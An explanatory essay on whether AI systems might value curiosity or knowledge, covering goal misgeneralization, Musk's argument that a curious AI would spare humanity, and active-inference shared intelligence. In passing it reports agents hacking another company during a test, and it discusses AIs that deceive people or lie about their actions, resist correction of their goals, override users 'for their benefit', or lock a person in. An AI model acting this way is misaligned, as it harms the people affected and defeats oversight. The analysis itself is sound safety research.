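| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for food did far worse than one with no rewards. It planned as if its current observations were all it needed to predict what would happen next, so it kept expecting food where it had eaten before and got stuck. A strong reward for novelty kept it moving. In another experiment, the best of 54,000 reward functions gave agents a small reward for opening boxes even during the half of their lives when the boxes were empty, so they already knew how to reach and open the boxes when food appeared.

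Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, which in the bird's case meant its poor memory. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could eat more than 1,100 times in 10,000 steps without any reward for novelty. They also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants than if it also valued intermediate things such as eating. This counts against the claim that powerful optimizers converge on curiosity, because the better an agent understands its world, the less it gains from the extra motive.

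But a powerful optimizer may start out weak. A commenter on Soares's essay grants that a superintelligence could produce curious behavior through planning, but asks how a system would become that capable. Experiments have shown that designer-written curiosity rewards are an effective way to train systems that can't yet plan so well. Such a system might then protect its curiosity as it grew more capable.

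Another commenter replies that artificial agents lack many of the constraints that made curiosity useful to animals. An animal has to learn what it can in one lifetime and can't copy another animal's brain, whereas a fleet of robots could pool everything its members experience. The fleet might explore best if each robot acted on a single hypothesis until the robot succeeded or broke, which is almost the opposite of curiosity. Which commenter is right will depend on how developers train their systems.

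### Means that trained agents keep pursuing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The mazes had twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

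Every key was worth having in training, so the agents never had a reason to learn when to stop. This is a simpler explanation of their behavior than that keys had become an end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar game, reports that it is difficult to define the goal such an agent pursues, and instead counts the keys the agent carries. No test level has more than three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

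More varied training reduces the problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin that agents were supposed to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level, and they learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it.

Goals learned early can also survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on other objects. When the agents could choose between two objects in new mazes, their preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out when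 setting the scores. After retraining, agents still placed some value on features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. So if a developer rewarded exploration early in training and stopped later, some of the preference might remain. However, the experiment tested this only for colors and shapes, not for things the agent had learned to use as a means.

Learning from human feedback could also lead an AI to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an imaginary AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices don't distinguish these cases, because people choose things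 partly for the results they expect.

A small mistake of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 20 but first requires a preparatory step with a reward of −1, and the agent then waits 100 steps for its next chance. An agent that does the task every time gets 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly assigns a reward of 1 to each step of preparation. Doing the task every time now gives 21 every 102 steps, but continuing to prepare gives 1 at every step. The agent will prepare forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step.

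The preparation could be research. If people prefer answers that show careful investigation, because investigation usually leads to the truth, the reward learned from their preferences may favor investigation even when nothing depends on the result. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for an example with three possible situations, and they expect their exact definition of mixing means with ends to be too strict for real systems. Still, this route needs only a common training method and people who value knowledge for its uses, without reflection by the agent or long evolution.

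### Why behavior doesn't settle the matter

In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked another company during a test. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test scored them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarizes *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An agent fascinated by the scorer might behave this way, but so might one that wanted only a high score, since knowing how a scorer works is an obvious way to score well.

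The same doubt remains when a model chooses its own tasks. If it regularly picked a research puzzle over a clerical job, it might value discovery, or it might have learned in training that people rate research more highly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals can lead to the same behavior throughout training and to different behavior only in new situations.

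A better experiment would offer an agent information that can't improve any of its decisions, like the drilling test when the old mine yields 90 tons. If the agent gave up paperclips for the information, it might value the knowledge itself, but it might also expect to use the result later, or be following a habit from training, like the agents that collected useless keys. A refusal would be easier to interpret. If an agent understood what it could learn and wouldn't give up one paperclip to learn it, it would value that knowledge for its own sake at less than a paperclip.

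## What such values would leave for human survival and human values

Developers might deliberately build an AI that values knowledge for its own sake, even if one would not arise by accident. Elon Musk has argued since founding the AI company xAI in 2023 that this would be the safest kind of AI. He expects it to keep humanity around because it would find people interesting.

### Musk's argument

Musk made his case in two online talks in July 2023. In the first, according to Dezeen, he said that building an AI to understand the universe was his best idea for AI safety. In the second, he said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together were probably less interesting than people.

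Musk gave a longer version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI must exist to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want to see where humanity was heading. He argued that killing everyone would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose the information humanity holds and the chance to see how people develop. Musk called these outcomes probable rather than certain, and he did not expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. When Patel remarked that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that humans have set aside protected areas for them.

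Musk still held this view in an October interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to Huxiu's edited Chinese version, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he argued that a curious AI would treat human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution and watch people from a distance, like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us," according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*.

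### Fruit flies and chimpanzees

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk's first version within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI, he argued, might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what it could from them, just as scientists have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

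The best reply is that a curious AI would have a reason to leave at least some human societies alone, because some subjects are worth watching undisturbed. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees behave in the wild has to leave them there, and dissecting a city would destroy most of what makes it a city. But curiosity would also give the AI a reason to interfere with other societies, since experiments reveal causes that observation alone can miss. Out of scientific curiosity, researchers also kept chimpanzees in laboratories and infected them with hepatitis, and concern for the animals helped to end this. People who protect chimpanzees usually care about what happens to them, and Musk's argument gives no reason to expect that the AI would care about humans in this way.

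### What eight billion people can teach

A curious AI might also need far fewer people than there are. Suppose it wants to know how common some trait is, such as left-handedness. This is like finding the bias of a coin, so 1,000 people should give it about 4.4 bits, as 1,000 tosses do. The expected total grows as half the logarithm of the number of people, so examining everyone else adds

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11.5 \text{ bits}$$

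The first thousand people provide about 0.004 bits each, and the rest provide about a billionth of a bit each. Even if the AI asked about a million unrelated traits, the rest of humanity would add only 11.5 million bits, or about 1.4 megabytes, which is less than many phone photos. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then study simulations. He adds that the AI wouldn't care whether the simulated people were conscious.

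However, people differ, so studying some of them does not reveal everything about the rest. If half of humanity prefers tea to coffee, learning which people do takes 1 bit per person, and the eight-billionth person adds as much as the first. History also keeps producing new developments, and nobody could have found out what printing would do to Europe by examining a thousand Europeans in 1400. If a person takes in about 100,000 bits a second, as Schmidhuber estimates, the people now alive would take in about 2×10<sup>24</sup> bits in total over 80-year lives. An AI that wanted to follow all of this would not run out of material soon.

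But an AI that values every particular fact equally has no special reason to observe people. At room temperature, about two and a half liters of air have an entropy of 2×10<sup>24</sup> bits, so recording the air's exact state once would take as many bits as recording everything those people will ever sense. An AI that wants general laws will learn most of what people can teach it from a fairly small sample, and one that wants particular facts can get them from almost anything. It would keep watching people only if it preferred the kind of facts that make up human history.

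Human curiosity favors some kinds of information over others. People follow wars, inventions and other people's love affairs, and few want to know the position of every molecule in a jar. Musk told Patel that Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which has "a bunch of rocks". Most people would agree, but they judge this with minds that evolved to pay attention to other people. A human society is arguably more complex than a rock by measures such as effective complexity, but a rainforest is also very complex by those measures, and an AI that followed them might still care about the wrong part of a person. Alexander imagines it finding that fingerprints form in a complex and unpredictable way, while people's taste in food depends on a few simple receptors. It might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people on sludge.

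### Compared with what?

Patel asked Musk whether humans are the most interesting arrangement of atoms. Musk answered that they are at least more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that an AI could turn humans into something more interesting. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, and that variety matters as well as quantity. Patel then suggested that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot.

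The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He argues that an AI that maximizes interest has to compare people with everything else it could do with the same resources, and that if it dislikes identical robots it can make them different. He also notes that Musk switches between two goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. An AI that only wants to understand could most easily predict humanity's future if humanity had none. Alexander gives the similar example of an AI that empties the solar system in order to know the position of every atom in it. An AI that valued learning over knowing wouldn't want this, because an empty solar system would leave it little to learn.

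In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. A laboratory using the same land and energy would presumably produce more of them.

Musk's best answer is that keeping humans takes so few resources that they don't have to be the most interesting thing in the universe. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, and Patel himself described a future in which people keep Earth while the robots have other star systems. This answer is weaker for an AI that hasn't yet left Earth, since people use over a third of the planet's land to produce food.

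An AI with the whole Sun would give up only a tiny share of its resources by sparing Earth, but it would do so only if it valued the result more than what it gave up. A paperclip maximizer would use Earth to make more clips. A curious AI would spare Earth for as long as it learned more from people than it could by using the planet's matter and sunlight for something else. If it cares mainly about general laws, it could eventually learn almost nothing from people. A reserve for a few thousand people, or a library of genomes and brain scans, would also preserve much of the information with fewer resources than a whole planet.

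### An agent that tries everything

An agent can also accidentally destroy what it studies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about agents that explore thoroughly and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward converges to the best it could get from its current position. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, even an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard.

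The theorem assumes that no way of acting in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this "No Heaven" assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops having recurring, recognizable opportunities to give it at least some fixed chance of happening.

The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a certain button exactly five times and never means to press it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen and gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth press. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't ignore the possibility and must press the button again. The same argument then applies to the seventh press, and to every press after that. If each press has a probability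 of at least ε of causing some event, the probability that *N* presses fail to cause it is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 presses and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

The title refers to the agent's destruction. The only alternative is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing many other abilities too. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try.

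The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history, including human extinction. In the long run, either humanity dies out or the agent stops having recurring opportunities to bring this about. The second outcome might be good, for example if people became too well protected or too widespread for the agent to wipe out. It might also happen because the agent had already destroyed itself. The theorem does not establish how likely either outcome is or when it would occur.

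It also doesn't apply to every curious agent. AIXI, for instance, can decide that exploring isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that yields a reward of 0.5 at every step and an uncertain one that yields nothing at first but may start yielding 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the uncertain action never yielding a reward and one quarter to it doing so from the start, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks to the safe action for good.

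The information-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2013 is cautious for a different reason. It avoids inescapable traps because a trap would end its learning. Yet BayesExp and Inq, two agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, also explore by seeking information and end up destroyed or incapacitated, apparently because they seek it in limited bursts and ignore the learning that a trap would prevent after a burst ends.

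The strongest version of Musk's argument is probably that an agent planning over its whole future has a reason to avoid irreversible losses. Human extinction can't be undone, so an AI unsure what it might later want to learn from people would be wise to keep them. But it would do so for its own benefit, and human extinction would not severely limit what it could learn if it still had galaxies to study. Stored records would reduce the loss further.

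Cohen and colleagues propose a safer way for a curious agent to explore. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor, who could be a human, choose its actions, and it does this more often when it expects to gain more information. They prove that, provided Mentee doesn't look ever further ahead as time passes, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls to zero. The safety guarantee depends on the mentor's judgment, because the mentor must not cause a disaster while exploring.

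### The other proposed values

Of the proposed values, curiosity supports Musk's argument best, because a curious agent has at least something to learn from people. The table covers only agents that maximize the quantity in the first column and nothing else.

| Value | What it would prize in people | When that runs out | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Behavior and biology it can't yet predict | When it has learned most of what its hypotheses leave open about people | Any experiment that teaches it more |
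| Compression progress | Patterns in human records that it hasn't found yet | When its compressor stops improving on them | A box that encrypts data and then reveals the key |
| Low surprise | Predictability | As soon as people do something unexpected | An empty, quiet planet |
| Open options | What people can do for it | When machines obey more reliably | Machines it controls completely |
| Complexity | Depends on the measure: energy flow, or functional information | At once for energy flow, since a kettle beats a person per kilogram | Factories, or engineered organisms |
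| Novelty | Behavior unlike any on record | When new people resemble recorded ones by its measure | New kinds of robot or simulated creature |

The third row could change if the agent's starting model expected a world full of people. An empty planet would then surprise the agent, so it would have a reason to keep them. In that case, the designers would have written a preference for people into the model, much as Berseth and colleagues made their Tetris agent prefer a checkerboard. An AI that maximized human empowerment would also need people to exist, but it might stop them from using their options.

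Novelty probably comes closest to what Musk has in mind, because people keep inventing things. But an agent that compared only how people move might find a dance and a fight equally interesting, and stop caring about either once it had seen enough.

### Survival without human values

People would survive in Alexander's tanks, or in a reserve run by an AI that let them do anything except interfere with it, but neither is what most people hope for. Musk hopes for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably among far more intelligent machines. Mowshowitz calls even that fairly dystopian, because with rare exceptions the humans' lives don't affect anything.

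Human values might also outlast human beings if machines that cared about friendship and fairness took over from us. Musk allows for this possibility, since he told Patel that he would consider the spread of intelligence into the future good, ideally with human intelligence included. But a universe full of curious machines would also satisfy his wish for intelligence to spread, even if none of them enjoyed anything or had a friend.

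Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) that a good future depends on systems with complex values. People care about many things, including pleasure, fairness, friendship, privacy and discovery, and no short formula seems to produce the whole list. A powerful optimizer that lacks one of these values will sacrifice any amount of it for the slightest gain in what it does value. For example, an AI that values only knowledge will choose a research program that uses prisoners and yields 1,001 units of knowledge over one that uses willing volunteers and yields 1,000.

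Someone who thinks curiosity leads to other human values could dispute the claim that no short formula captures them. Schmidhuber, for example, explains science, art and humor by compression progress alone. If he were right, a curious AI might compose music and tell jokes. But under his theory it would have no reason to want people to hear the music, or to keep composing if it found an easier source of compression progress.

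An agent can be good at finding the truth without having the other values. Patel gave the example of scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who discovered new physics while serving those governments. Musk answered that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse the physicists, but it also implies that careful truth-seeking can serve almost any purpose. Musk also said that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, so developers could train AIs by testing the designs they produce against reality. Patel replied that an AI could satisfy the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done.

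### Curiosity as one value among several

Musk often mentions other values. In January 2026 he listed the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, as curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats*. He told Patel that he would remind Grok who its "daddy" was and tell it to expand human consciousness. In July he said that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness into the far future, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). By December he wanted AI to have American values such as freedom of thought and action, according to an interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). An AI with those values would have reasons to treat people well even if it no longer found them interesting.

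How much a second value helps depends on how the AI combines the two. Suppose it gives knowledge a weight of 0.99 and human welfare a weight of 0.01, and divides its resources between them, with a share *x* going to research. If each unit of resources always adds the same amount of either good, the AI maximizes

$$0.99\,x + 0.01\,(1-x)$$

and spends everything on research. If both goods have diminishing returns, so that the first units matter much more than later ones, it might instead maximize

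$$0.99\,\ln x + 0.01\,\ln(1-x)$$

and spend 99% on research and 1% on people. For an AI that had collected all the Sun's energy, that 1% would be about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A weak concern for people could therefore be enough to give them a rich future, but only if its returns diminish in this way. The concern would also have to be for the right thing. An AI that measured welfare by bodily health, for example, might use the 1% to keep everyone in very good condition in tanks.

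If an AI is curious and also cares about people, its care protects them, while its curiosity mostly adds risk by giving it a reason to experiment on them. Curiosity adds little benefit, because an AI that cared about people would investigate what they want anyway.

Developers would also have to instill the intended values, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. In 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. If Anyone Builds It treats this as evidence that training for truth-seeking doesn't make an AI care about truth. The episode shows that a short instruction can have effects its writers didn't intend, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would want. The difficulty applies as much to kindness and obedience as to curiosity.

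Alexander grants that xAI is no worse off than other companies in this respect, but he thinks curiosity is a particularly dangerous value to get slightly wrong. An AI rewarded for curious behavior might pass every test by exploring lost cities and sending probes to Neptune, while its actual goal was something else that produced the same behavior. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and so forbid people to have children because children would make the world harder to know. Or it might be curious about whatever is most complex, by a measure on which random noise scores higher than human beings.

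Musk does not want to simply write a moral code into the AI, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use. He also fears the so-called Waluigi effect, named after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. This is the idea that training an AI to be good also teaches it what being bad would involve, so it could flip to being bad. Alexander doubts that this happens often, and notes that a curious AI could flip in the same way and come to prefer boring moon rocks to people. He shares some of Musk's worry about imposing one group's morality, and hopes that AI will one day be able to reason about morality for itself, starting from principles such as kindness and freedom.

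For now, he would prefer AIs that follow orders. If Musk ordered an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it began vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. If curiosity were its final goal, it would have no reason to listen, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

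## Shared human–AI intelligence through active inference

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) expect superintelligence to be a worldwide network in which people, robots, sensors and programs keep exchanging what they believe, rather than the single, very powerful AI whose goal Musk and Alexander disagree about. They call this shared intelligence and hope that its members will come to understand one another and pursue common goals. The proposal relies on active inference, in which an agent acts to make its observations match its model's predictions, so those predictions also serve as its preferences. All 20 contributors list as an affiliation the research laboratory of VERSES AI, a company that later sold software based on active inference.

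### How agents share beliefs

Friston and colleagues imagine someone in a dark room who feels a tail, some legs and a trunk, and works out that there is an elephant. Six people could work it out faster by calling out what they feel, but only if they all know what a trunk is. AI systems would need the same kind of common ground. Each agent would have an explicit model divided into factors, such as what an object is and where it is, and would share some factors with other agents. Agents would send each other probabilities, which convey both what they believe and how confident they are. Each message would also need a label for its factor and an address for its source, so Friston and colleagues propose a new communication protocol. An agent would attend to the messages it expected to learn the most from.

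In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three agents that each see part of a scene and broadcast their beliefs, like birds keeping a lookout for predators. In further simulations, a young agent learned the others' language, and three agents that started without a language developed one.

Agents that share beliefs can also mislead one another. Suppose two agents each think there is a 60% chance that an object is behind a door, because both started with the same hunch. If each treats the other's belief as fresh evidence, both become 69% confident, then 84%, then 96%, although neither has looked. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) found this kind of echo chamber when simulated agents searched for an object. In another run, four agents started convinced that the object was in a certain place. They kept believing this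 after going there and repeatedly failing to see the object, because the others' beliefs outweighed each agent's own observations.

Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observation implied, without their earlier beliefs. They found the object about as often as agents that shared full beliefs, and more often than agents that didn't communicate. But people rarely talk this way. A friend says that a restaurant is good without saying how much last night's meal should change anyone's opinion of it. A network that included people would have to separate their evidence from their prior beliefs.

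### The stages of development

Friston and colleagues set out five stages. By "sentient" they mean only that a system responds to what it senses.

| Stage | What the system does | Status in the proposal | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Learns to produce outputs that score well, like most current AI | Already exists | – |
| Sentient | Updates beliefs and chooses actions for both preferred outcomes and information | Prototypes exist | 6 months |
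| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting; roughly artificial general intelligence | Prototypes exist | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Models the perspectives of its users and of other AIs | Theory established, prototypes provisional | 2 years |
| Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other AIs | Theory established, prototypes an aspiration | 8 years |

The proposal's timeframe for sympathetic AI, counted from its release in December 2022, ended in 2024. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, say that an ability sympathetic AI depends on, representing other agents whose models differ from one's own, "remains to be developed".

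### Predicting people without caring about them

Part of the case for alignment is that an agent seeking a predictable world has a reason to understand the agents around it. Agents that model each other well surprise each other less. But an agent can predict people accurately and still not care what happens to them. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a competitive agent could use a good model of others to manipulate or deceive them.

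Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested the difference between predicting and caring. Albarracin also worked on the 2022 proposal. Two simulated agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Each agent chose moves by a weighted score, where lower is better:

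$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

*G*<sub>self</sub> and *G*<sub>other</sub> are the negatives of the points the agent expects itself and its partner to get. The researchers set λ, the weight on the partner's points. Some agents also learned about their partner's character from its moves, and their score included the information they expected to gain about that character.

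| Both agents | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no learning about the partner | 0% of rounds | 100% |
| λ = 0, learning about the partner | 0% | 96% |
| λ = 0.6, learning about the partner | 95% | 0% |

Averaged over 25 runs, learning to predict the partner produced no cooperation between agents that didn't care about each other's points, and slightly increased it between agents that did. When an agent with λ = 0.4 faced a partner with λ = 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% of rounds.

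An agent with λ = 0.6 cooperated in practically every round while its selfish partner defected, and it finished about 5 points per round behind. It expected the defection, but by its own score cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and defecting was worth only 1. Each agent could predict the other almost perfectly, but Albarracin and colleagues point out that better prediction gives such an agent no way to withdraw its cooperation, because λ is fixed.

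### A door that locks at dusk

An agent can also make someone predictable by limiting what they can do. Suppose Maya lives in a building whose front door an AI controls. She likes to go out three evenings in four, at random. While the door stays unlocked, the AI's surprise about whether she is in averages 0.81 bits each evening. If it locks the door at dusk, Maya can't go out, so it always knows where she is, and once she learns the routine, she always knows what it will do.

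A defender can answer that Maya's model contains her preferences, so a locked door should surprise her in the theory's sense. Da Costa and colleagues build their account of alignment on this idea. They define an agent's well-being as

$$\text{well-being} = \log P(d)$$

where *d* is the agent's data and *P* is the agent's own model. Harm is the negative of well-being. An AI is aligned with a person if the person's model makes its behavior probable. Maya's model gives an evening at home a probability of one quarter, so being locked in costs her 2 bits, compared with an average of 0.81 bits when she goes out as she likes. An AI that maximized her well-being would therefore leave the door open, at least on the first evening.

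But Da Costa and colleagues also hold that agents can learn their preferences from experience. Suppose Maya's model is a tally that starts with three evenings out and one in, and she adds a mark each evening. After 12 evenings behind a locked door, she assigns a probability of 13 in 16 to another evening in, so it carries only 0.3 bits of surprise. By this measure she is better off locked in. Her surprise over 100 evenings would total about 17 bits, compared with about 84 if she went out as she liked, because her choices would keep varying.

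The definition therefore gives the wrong answer if people's expectations can adapt to bad treatment. Some preferences, such as the body's need for water, adapt very little. For the others, designers could have the AI judge by the expectations Maya had before it started locking the door, but the definition gives no reason to prefer those expectations.

### Helpful agents and cautious agents

Da Costa and colleagues see another gap in their definition, since a rock at rest also behaves just as people expect without being helpful. They therefore sketch an agent whose only preference is that a person suffer little harm, a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. The agent would choose plans that it predicts will keep harm close to the low levels it prefers, and would try to reduce its uncertainty about how the person is doing. They expect it to learn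 to obey orders, because disobedience usually causes harm as they define it.

Such an agent would also disobey a person whenever it judged that disobeying was better for them, and might deceive them for the same reason. Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what these agents can do until they understand people well enough. They call how to weigh several people's well-being a complex ethical and societal question. They also say that nobody is close to building such agents beyond toy examples.

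They also expect active inference to make agents cautious, because an agent is penalized for outcomes to which its preferences give a low probability. How cautious it is depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 0.9 to a good result, 0.0999 to a mediocre one and 0.0001 to a disaster. Leaving out the term for uncertainty, a plan that is certain to produce the mediocre result scores −ln 0.0999 = 2.30. A plan with a 99% chance of the good result and a 1% chance of disaster scores

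$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.9} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001} \approx 0.14$$

The agent chooses the option with the lower score, so it accepts a 1% risk of disaster to avoid a mediocre result. To make it refuse, its designers would have to assign disaster a probability below about 10<sup>−98</sup>.

### Shared models and shared preferences

Friston and colleagues argue that shared goals come from shared models. In active inference an agent's preferences are part of its model, so two agents with identical models would have the same preferences. But agents need to share only some factors of their models to exchange beliefs. A poacher and a gamekeeper feeling an elephant in a dark room could compare what they feel, agree that it is an elephant, and want opposite things done with it. Identical preferences can also conflict, as when two people both want the last seat on a bus.

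Agents that interact for long enough may come to share expectations and goals. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* describes members of a group aligning their expectations through dialogue, which makes them better at predicting each other. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations converge on one model, so that each agent adopts the group's goal, though perhaps only over evolutionary time. Such convergence could satisfy everyone's preferences and still be bad for people if people, rather than AIs, did most of the adapting.

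Friston and colleagues warn that networks of shared intelligence could lose their diversity of views or settle into something like the relation between predators and prey. They argue that these networks have to protect individuality because each person knows things that nobody else does. In this argument, as in Musk's for a curious AI, people matter only as sources of information, which the network may one day get more easily elsewhere.

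### Inspecting explicit models

A model made of named states and probabilities is much easier for people to examine than a neural network with billions of unlabeled weights. Friston and colleagues expect this to help people find biases in AI systems, though they don't think technology alone will remove bias or prevent abuses of power.

The Prisoner's Dilemma agents show both the advantage and its limits. Their models have only four states, one for each combination of moves, and anyone can read off λ. Each model also explicitly lists preferences over the four outcomes, but that list doesn't determine the agent's moves. A separate part of the program calculates the points and applies λ, so an inspector who read only the preferences in the model would miss the number that distinguishes a cooperative agent from an exploitative one.

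Larger systems would be harder to check. Da Costa and colleagues suggest using neural networks to speed up some of the reasoning. They also want agents to discover the structure of their own models. Nobody will have named the states in advance, so an inspector could read every probability in the model without knowing what all of its states stand for.

### What VERSES built

Most of the evidence for belief sharing and empathy comes from small simulations, many of them by people connected with VERSES. The most impressive result that Da Costa and colleagues cite is AXIOM, a program that learned arcade games within 10,000 steps, much faster than standard deep-learning methods. Friston and several others who worked on the 2022 proposal helped develop AXIOM. Its performance supports the claim that agents with explicit models can learn quickly, but the games don't test alignment with people. Da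 Costa and Friston list VERSES as an affiliation on the 2024 paper, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

VERSES AI's commercial product was Genius, a system for making predictions and decisions under uncertainty. *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026) reports that the company had built an active-inference model of financial markets to inform one client's investment decisions. The client would continue to assess how well the company's models worked. The announcement doesn't name the client or give any results, and VERSES AI, which published it, had a commercial interest in the work.

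VERSES has since stopped this work. In February, VERSES AI (2026) announced that its founders Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, who had both worked on the 2022 proposal, had resigned for personal reasons. In June, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. By July its interim chief executive and chief financial officer had also resigned, and VERSES AI (2026) said it might not find a deal to keep operating. The proposal has therefore lost its main commercial backer four years before the date it gave for shared intelligence, though companies fail for many reasons and this is weak evidence about the theory.

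### Compared with other ways of learning preferences

Researchers already had methods for inferring people's goals from their behavior. Da Costa and colleagues say that, unlike those methods, their approach would require the AI to discover the general form of the other person's model instead of knowing it in advance, and would have the AI ask questions to find out what people want. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (2023), a position paper by a supporter, calls the potential benefits "hard to overstate" but says the necessary technology isn't available yet.

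, a position paper by a supporter, calls the potential benefits "hard to overstate" but says that the necessary technology isn't available yet.

Both approaches also have to guess people's reasons from their behavior. Someone who always takes the stairs may like the exercise or may think the elevator is broken. Active inference puts beliefs and preferences in the same model, but this doesn't make them easier to tell apart. Marklund and colleagues' imaginary Alice, who eats vegetables only for her health, would pose the same problem.

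Asking Alice what she wants would help. Active inference gives an agent a built-in reason to ask, but an ordinary agent that is unsure what she wants would also ask whenever the answer could improve its decisions.
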